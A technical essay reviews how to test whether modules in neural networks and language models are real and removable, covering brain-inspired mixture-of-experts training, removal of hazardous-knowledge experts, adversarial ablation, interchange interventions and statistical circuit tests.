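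Removing the language expert caused large losses on most tasks, so it is necessary but not selective. The human brain differs in this respect, as AlKhamissi and colleagues cite evidence that damage to its language network can leave general reasoning intact. In their models, the early layers send nearly all text through the language expert first. A text benchmark also can't measure whether a model that can't read can still reason.

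A double dissociation would require a social task on which the model does worse without the social expert but not without the logic expert. None of the four benchmarks is mainly about other people's thoughts. The evidence for the social expert consists largely of sample replies. In one, the model answered a personal message coherently but without much empathy when the researchers switched off the social expert and kept the language and logic experts.

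Comparing the logic and social experts on maths is also hard to interpret, because the router sends most maths tokens to the logic expert and few to the social expert. Removing an expert that processes most of the tokens will usually cause more damage than removing one that processes few, even if the heavily used expert has learned nothing special. The researchers had a suitable control, a model with the same four copies of each layer and the same training data but no assigned roles. They removed its experts too, but used the results only to find its best score. Removing the expert that the control uses most on maths, and measuring the damage to maths and to everything else, would show how much the roles add.

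### How much follows from the labels

The logic expert's 1,027 training examples included 627 maths problems, 100 of them from GSM8K. Showing that performance on GSM8K depends on the logic expert is therefore close to a check that the labels worked. It isn't evidence that maths and social reasoning are naturally separate in language models, since the researchers separated them by hand.

The labels don't guarantee that the experts will specialise, though. When the researchers copied only the MLPs and let the experts share attention, as most MoE models do, the same training gave much less consistent results. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model specialised as intended, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 model didn't. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't explain why size should matter, so for now, success at 3 billion parameters with separate attention is weak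 evidence about much larger models.

The models also learned some structure that the labels did not specify. In all five, the router used the language expert in early layers and the specialists in later ones. On a separate set of 1,000 six-word sentences, how strongly the router favoured the social expert correlated at 0.7 with human judgements of whether a sentence was about someone's mental state.

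To check the experts independently, the researchers borrowed localisers from neuroscience. A localiser contrasts two tasks, such as reading sentences and reading lists of non-words, to identify the brain regions in a network by their stronger response to one of the tasks. The researchers applied localisers to the model's units and checked which experts contained the most selective 10%. The localiser for the multiple demand network mostly picked out the logic expert. The language localiser picked out the language expert in early layers, but the world expert in later ones.

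The theory of mind localiser worked least well. On their project page, AlKhamissi and colleagues write that it failed to identify units in the social expert, probably because the set of test items was too small. In the paper, they report that the match improves with model size. The localiser used only 10 pairs of stories, against 240 pairs for language, so neither result is strong evidence. All the localisers measure which units respond, which depends partly on which expert the router sends the text to. They are useful for checking the router, but they can't replace an ablation.

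The study lacks a version with arbitrary labels. If the researchers had divided the same 19 datasets among the experts at random and trained in the same three stages, they could have seen whether the brain's division is easier to learn or lasts longer than an arbitrary one. They say the method should work for other meaningful divisions, such as technical fields or languages.

Roles did help compared with having four experts and no roles, but the models still didn't clearly beat ordinary dense ones:

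| Base model | Test | Dense | Four experts, no roles | Four experts with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | GSM8K | 36.8 | 30.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | MMLU | 29.7 | 27.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | GSM8K | 58.0 | 51.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 3 billion | MMLU | 48.6 | 45.2 | 45.4 |

### Human labels or document boundaries

Ai2 had tried labels before EMO. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained each expert separately on a named dataset, such as news, code or maths, alongside a frozen public model, and then joined the experts with a router. Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news articles and had little effect on other tasks. EMO lacks this kind of test. However, news was an easy choice because there was little performance to lose. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news, against 80.7 for the full system. Maths would be a tougher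 test, because the public model scored 8.2 and the full system 48.5.

Ai2 says it moved away from labels because they are expensive to produce for a whole training corpus, many documents don't fit a single category, and people may choose categories that don't suit the model. Fixed categories also leave it unclear which expert should handle a subject they don't cover. EMO avoids these problems by using document boundaries, which are already in the data.

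But assigning experts by document is crude, because each document gets only one pool. Any virology in a farming manual may end up among the experts for farming. GPT-4o's labels change from sentence to sentence, so one answer can move between social reasoning and logic. EMO's groups also partly follow the type of document, such as news reports or film reviews, which isn't the same as an ability.

For removal, labels have the further advantage that the developer knows before training which experts should hold the target. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* shows what that makes possible. The study used labels to train new experts on hazardous knowledge, and removing those experts lowered scores as follows, in percentage points:

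| Model | Subject removed | Loss on the subject | Largest loss on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | biosecurity | 48.4 | 2.9 |
| Intern-S2 | biosecurity | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 | biosecurity | 37.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | cybersecurity | 18.4 | 1.1 |
| Intern-S2 | cybersecurity | 26.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 | cybersecurity | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Five of the six removals are selective by the one-third limit from *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*. The exception is removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4, which lowered performance on GSM8K as much as on cybersecurity. This removal would also meet the limit after further instruction training, with losses of 11.1 and 2.2 points. The general tests are broad averages, though, so they partly hide the damage to neighbouring subjects.

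The new experts account for only part of these results, because the researchers had used an unlearning method to remove hazardous knowledge from the rest of the model before each comparison. In Intern-S2, removing the biosecurity experts before the unlearning step lowered the score by only 15.1 points, from 79.4% to 64.3%. Much of the knowledge was still elsewhere in the model, even though the labels had assigned it to those experts. EMO's training doesn't specify which experts should learn a subject, so one would expect at least as much of that subject to remain outside the experts its router favours.

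## Tests that distinguish real modules from artefacts of the method

Suppose a network adds up the contributions of three nodes, and on a certain prompt they contribute +5, −5 and +1. The output is 1. Deleting the first two nodes leaves it at 1, so a search for the smallest circuit would keep the third node and discard the others. Other deletions give a different picture:

| Nodes deleted | Output | Change |
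|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | – |
| first and second | 1 | 0 |
| first | −4 | −5 |
| second | 6 | +5 |
| third | 0 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | −1 |

Suppose three nodes contribute 5, −5 and 1 to a network's output on one prompt. A circuit containing only the third node matches the network's output of 1, but only because the first two nodes cancel, and each of those has five times the effect of the third. If the second node contributes −2 on the next prompt, the network's output rises to 4, while the circuit still gives 1. Pruning searches like those used on sparse transformers are prone to finding circuits that rely on such cancellations.

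### Random and adversarial ablation

One remedy is to choose the deletions randomly or adversarially instead of letting the search choose them. If the first two nodes don't matter, then removing either of them, or part of either, should also be harmless. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be random numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the two nodes' contributions. The output becomes $5m_1 - 5m_2 + 1$, which is wrong by 1.67 on average. An adversary who sets one multiplier to 1 and the other to 0 makes it wrong by 5.

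Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built this test into a method for splitting a trained network's weights into simple parts. Each part is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and the parts of a weight matrix add up to roughly the original. For every input, small extra networks predict the importance $g_c$ of each part $c$, from 0 to 1. The method then runs the model with each part multiplied by

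$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always stays whole, and a part with importance 0 can have any multiplier from 0 to 1. Training penalises both high importance and any change in the model's output. In the three-node example, the first two nodes couldn't both get an importance of 0, because random multipliers would usually upset their balance.

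The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but random multipliers are a weak test in bigger networks. If 1,000 parts each add 1 to the output and another 1,000 each subtract 1, random multipliers typically shift the output by about 13, but the worst choice shifts it by 1,000. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary that uses gradients to look for the most damaging multipliers that the importance values allow. In an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the new version found about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed 205 on average at each token position.

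Requiring that unimportant components can be removed in any combination also rules out a cruder artefact. Someone could invent a separate component for every prompt, tune it to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, and declare it unimportant for all others. These components would fit every known prompt perfectly without depending on how the network works. But they would fail the test, because some combinations leave components for different prompts running together, and these would interfere with each other.

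The decomposition of the language model only partly passes this kind of test. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can still ruin the output. Even without an adversary, keeping only the parts with importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached with about 12% of its training computation.

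Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to be robust to the ablations that people might realistically perform. They don't think it has to survive every adversary, because an adversary can choose ablations that add up tiny accidental effects from parts that play almost no role. Their standard is workable for a removable module because there are few realistic ablations to test. A developer might switch the module off, run it at partial strength or combine it with other modules, and Roland and colleagues tried all of these with GRAM.

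The test can also be too strict. Suppose the first two nodes cancel on every prompt. Scaling them separately shows that both matter, but multiplying both by the same number $m$ always gives $5m - 5m + 1 = 1$, so the pair appears to do nothing. The result depends on whether the tester treats the nodes as one unit or two. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem, since it ablates small parts separately and only later groups them into larger ones.

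### Interchange interventions

An ablation can show that a part matters, but it shows little about what the part computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory for testing more specific claims. Roughly, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

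An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network holds a particular variable. In the two-name task from the GPT-2 studies, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The network might have a variable for whether the giver was named first or second, and answer with the other name. To test this, an experimenter runs the network on another sentence, in which the giver was named first, and saves the activations of the part that supposedly holds the variable. Inserting them into the run on the mango sentence should change the answer to "Kristi", because the variable now indicates that the first person named is the giver. The intervention's accuracy is the share of sentence pairs on which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

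An interchange intervention is a stricter test than an ablation because it has to produce a particular wrong answer, not just stop the network from giving the right one. In this example, the wrong answer also makes little sense as English, so the network is unlikely to produce it merely because the intervention disrupted its processing.

A variable may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore often translate the activations into new coordinates with an invertible map $\phi$, swap some of the coordinates, and translate back. If $h$ holds the activations on the mango sentence and $h'$ those on the other sentence, the network continues with

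$$\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\,\phi(h'))\big)$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Saha and colleagues looked for modules in recurrent networks in a similar way.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

The theory doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit, a map exists that matches any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

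- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- every layer can lead to every possible output, given the right activations;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm;
- the network solves the task.

This result is possible because, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them. The map can then compute the algorithm's variable and produce activations that lead to the predicted answer. The map itself can therefore implement the algorithm, even if the network doesn't use it.

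Experiments suggest that the last assumption isn't necessary. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the two-name task. Untrained models of every size, with random weights, matched the algorithm with 100% accuracy, so a perfect score is possible even when there is no module to find. The two smallest trained models, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm, but less accurately.

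These maps may have memorised their training data. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues report that their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the training sentences. Drori's circuits for sparse models failed in much the same way when the two names had the same gender. Ordinary held-out data therefore isn't enough, and the test has to include inputs on which the algorithm and a memorised pattern give different answers.

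Another reply is to keep the maps linear. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in line with the model's own ability at the task, as it should in a fair test. However, there is good evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

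I think that conclusion is right, but it matters much less for some modules than for others. Before training, developers chose the positions of GRAM's virology module and the neurons reserved by gradient routing. Finding these modules therefore doesn't require a learned map, which could itself perform the computation attributed to the module. The problem is serious for modules located in a finished network with a learned map or mask. For these, running the same search on an untrained network gives a baseline for how much the search can achieve by itself.

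### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned several common claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had compiled from written programs, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models. One continues a repeated sequence (the induction circuit), and one fills in variable names in Python documentation. The last two are from GPT-2 small, where one does the two-name task and the other completes a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

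The three strictest tests were:

| Test | Requirement | Trained-model circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often | none |
| Independence | without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its original scores | induction |
| Minimality | every connection matters more than irrelevant ones added at random | induction, Python |

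Both compiled circuits passed all three tests, which suggests the tests aren't impossibly strict. Neither GPT-2 circuit passed any of them. Removing about half the connections from the circuit that handles years, or about a fifth from the one that handles names, had little effect on how well the circuit matched the full model.

Two looser tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The GPT-2 circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they include unnecessary connections and leave out parts of the model that affect the score.

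When Shi and colleagues tested necessity by replacing activations with those from a matched prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing everything. The three-node example shows how this can happen: deleting the first node changes the output by 5, but deleting all three changes it by only 1. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

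Passing the strict tests is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes each one unless the data reveal a fault, and a small sample is less likely to reveal one. Under the stricter rule in the Command A+ study, a small sample instead makes a real module more likely to fail. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

Random circuits are also an easy comparison for a circuit found by searching. The search has rejected thousands of worse candidates, so its result should beat a random circuit even if it uses the wrong mechanism. A circuit found by searching an untrained network, or by searching for a nonsense task like Drori's, would be a fairer comparison. The equivalence test would probably reject Drori's nonsense circuit, because that circuit does a task that the full model can't. But the test could easily miss the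 circuits that rely on the wrong name, since they fail only on prompts unlike those used in the search.

All of these tests measure performance only on the circuit's own task, so they can help to detect artefacts but can't establish causal separability.

### Specialisation and reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compared functions directly. They proposed that a modular network should specialise, using different weights for very different functions, and should reuse the same weights when it needs the same function in several places.

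One study trained a mask over a frozen network to find the weights for a function. The mask can keep or remove a weight but can't rescale it, because rescaling would make it easier for the mask to change what the network computes.

In one experiment, networks added or multiplied two numbers and gave the last two digits of the result, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the middle layers were somewhat specialised.

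In the other experiment, the network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to compute both $a + b$ and $c + d$. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs. Reuse would have been efficient because the two operations are identical, but the network learned addition twice. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Weights kept | Feedforward, $a+b$ | Feedforward, $c+d$ | LSTM, $a+b$ | LSTM, $c+d$ |
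|---|---|---|---|---|
| those selected for $a+b$ | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| all the others | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

An LSTM is a type of recurrent network, and guessing would score 1%. The second row is the better evidence because the search used only examples of $a + b$, so it couldn't have tuned the remaining weights to compute $c + d$. Removing the selected weights lowered the feedforward network's score by 80 points on the first sum and about 6 on the second, and the LSTM separated the two sums even more cleanly. By the usual definition, both networks contain causally separable modules, though nobody trained them to be modular.

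The network's two addition modules are each specific to particular inputs and outputs, so removing addition from the network would require finding both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the location of the inputs and outputs affects sharing more than the similarity of the operations does. They suspect that sending data to a shared module is hard to learn because the same weights have to both route the data and transform it. If large transformers behave the same way, a model might have separate modules for arithmetic in prose and in code, and a test that uses only one kind of text would miss the other module.

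Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested whether a small transformer shares computation between two arithmetic tasks it had learned. Both tasks need the remainder of $a$ after division by 29. The first also needs the remainder of $b$ after division by 31, and the second the remainder of $c$ after division by 23.

Circuit probing learns a mask that selects neurons within one attention or MLP block. The selected neurons should have a combined output that is similar across inputs where a chosen variable has the same value, and different across inputs where the value differs. The researchers then remove those neurons and test what the model can still do.

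Removing the circuit for $a$ should ruin both tasks, and it did. Removing the circuit for $b$ or $c$ should ruin only one task. Each removal ruined its own task, but the other task kept only some of its performance, so the separation was partial. This test is stricter than one that expects selectivity everywhere, because a method that makes everything look separate would fail on $a$.

The transformer's reuse of $a$ is consistent with what Csordás and colleagues found, since $a$ arrives in the same position for both tasks. The remainder of $c$ served as a negative control, because the model has no use for it in the first task. Circuit probing found little sign of this remainder, but a flexible non-linear probe, a classifier trained to read a variable from the activations, recovered it reliably. Like the flexible maps, the probe could compute a variable that the model wasn't using.

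### When separate wiring leads to specialisation

Béna and Goodman controlled the structure of their two-group network in advance, so they could ask what else it takes to make the groups specialise. Their measure subtracts off-target information from on-target information. In one version, they freeze the network and train a new classifier to identify each digit from one group's activity. If $M_{g,k}$ is the accuracy for digit $k$ from group $g$, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1, then

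$$F_g = M_{g,1} - M_{g,2}, \qquad F = \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{2}$$

Suppose the classifier identifies the first group's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 37% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.3, and their difference, $F_1$, is 0.6. If the second group favours its own digit by the same amount, $F_2$ is −0.6 and the network's specialisation $F$ is 0.6. A group that carries full information about both digits scores 0 because its two rescaled values are equal.

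Two other versions, based on ablation and on correlations in activity, gave similar trends. Besides the sparse connections between the groups, several features of the design affected specialisation:

- A bottleneck of five neurons before the output increased it, perhaps because the groups then had to do more of the work themselves.
- A shared output increased it compared with separate outputs, where one group often ended up making all the decisions.
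- Drawing the two inputs from different sets of letters, instead of the same set of digits, increased it.

These results suggest that developers should consider a module's inputs and outputs as well as its internal connections. Training on independent tasks isn't always enough to produce separate modules. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things still mixed them within each group of units, unless training penalised the information the groups shared.

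Specialisation also changed while the network was running. It dropped as soon as densely connected groups exchanged information, and it kept falling when the inputs were noisy. When one digit appeared before the other, both groups at first specialised in that digit. The same group could therefore appear specialised or unspecialised depending on when it was measured. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that different experts in a mixture-of-experts model mattered for reading a prompt and for writing an answer. A claim that a module is separable should therefore state the positions in the text at which it was tested.

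### Matching the evidence to the three readings

These tests answer different questions, and a module can do well on one while the others remain open:

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same search on an untrained network or a nonsense task | the result isn't an artefact of the search | whether the part also serves other functions |
| Random or adversarial ablation of the discarded parts | the discarded parts don't merely cancel | whether the part also serves other functions |
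| Removal of the part and of matched random parts, scored on many functions | the part is causally separable | whether ordinary training would also produce it |
| A model trained without the modular method | the method made a difference | whether the ordinary model has a similar module elsewhere |
| Interventions in an ordinary model | the module was already there | whether anyone can remove it cleanly |

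For the third row, removing random experts in the Command A+ study shows how much damage to expect from removing any part of that size. The filtered models in the GRAM study show how much of a function should survive a clean removal. Neither comparison can show that a module is latent.

The fourth row is easy to misread because the same function may sit in different heads in the two models, as in Kerce's comparison. To show that training created the module, researchers would need to search the ordinary model as thoroughly as the modular one. Even then, failing to find the module in the ordinary model is only moderate evidence that it isn't there.

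Evidence for latent modularity has to come from an unaltered model. One approach is to find a module in a modular model and translate it into an ordinary dense one, as Gao and colleagues did with their bridges between sparse and dense transformers. But a bridge is a learned map, so Sutter and colleagues' result calls for caution. A useful control would be to train a bridge to a dense model with random weights. If edits through that bridge worked equally well, the original bridge's success would not be evidence about what the trained dense model had learned.

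Another approach is to choose a division of tasks in advance and test whether it predicts how an ordinary model behaves when parts are removed. Han and colleagues did this with their four domains from neuroscience. The groups they recovered from the overlaps between neurons agreed with those domains at 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pattern of damage was also fairly consistent across the six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.59. This supports latent specialisation, but mean and zero ablation had small effects, so the results do not show latent modules that someone could remove.

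The same approach could help show whether EMO's training created its modules. An experimenter would measure which subjects can be removed separately from EMO, then predict that the same subjects can be separated at the level of neurons in the standard model trained on the same data. If the prediction succeeded, standard training probably produces much of the division too, and EMO's training mainly moves it into whole experts. The experimenter would need to allow for how similar the texts are, because two subjects with very different vocabularies might be easy to separate in almost any language model.
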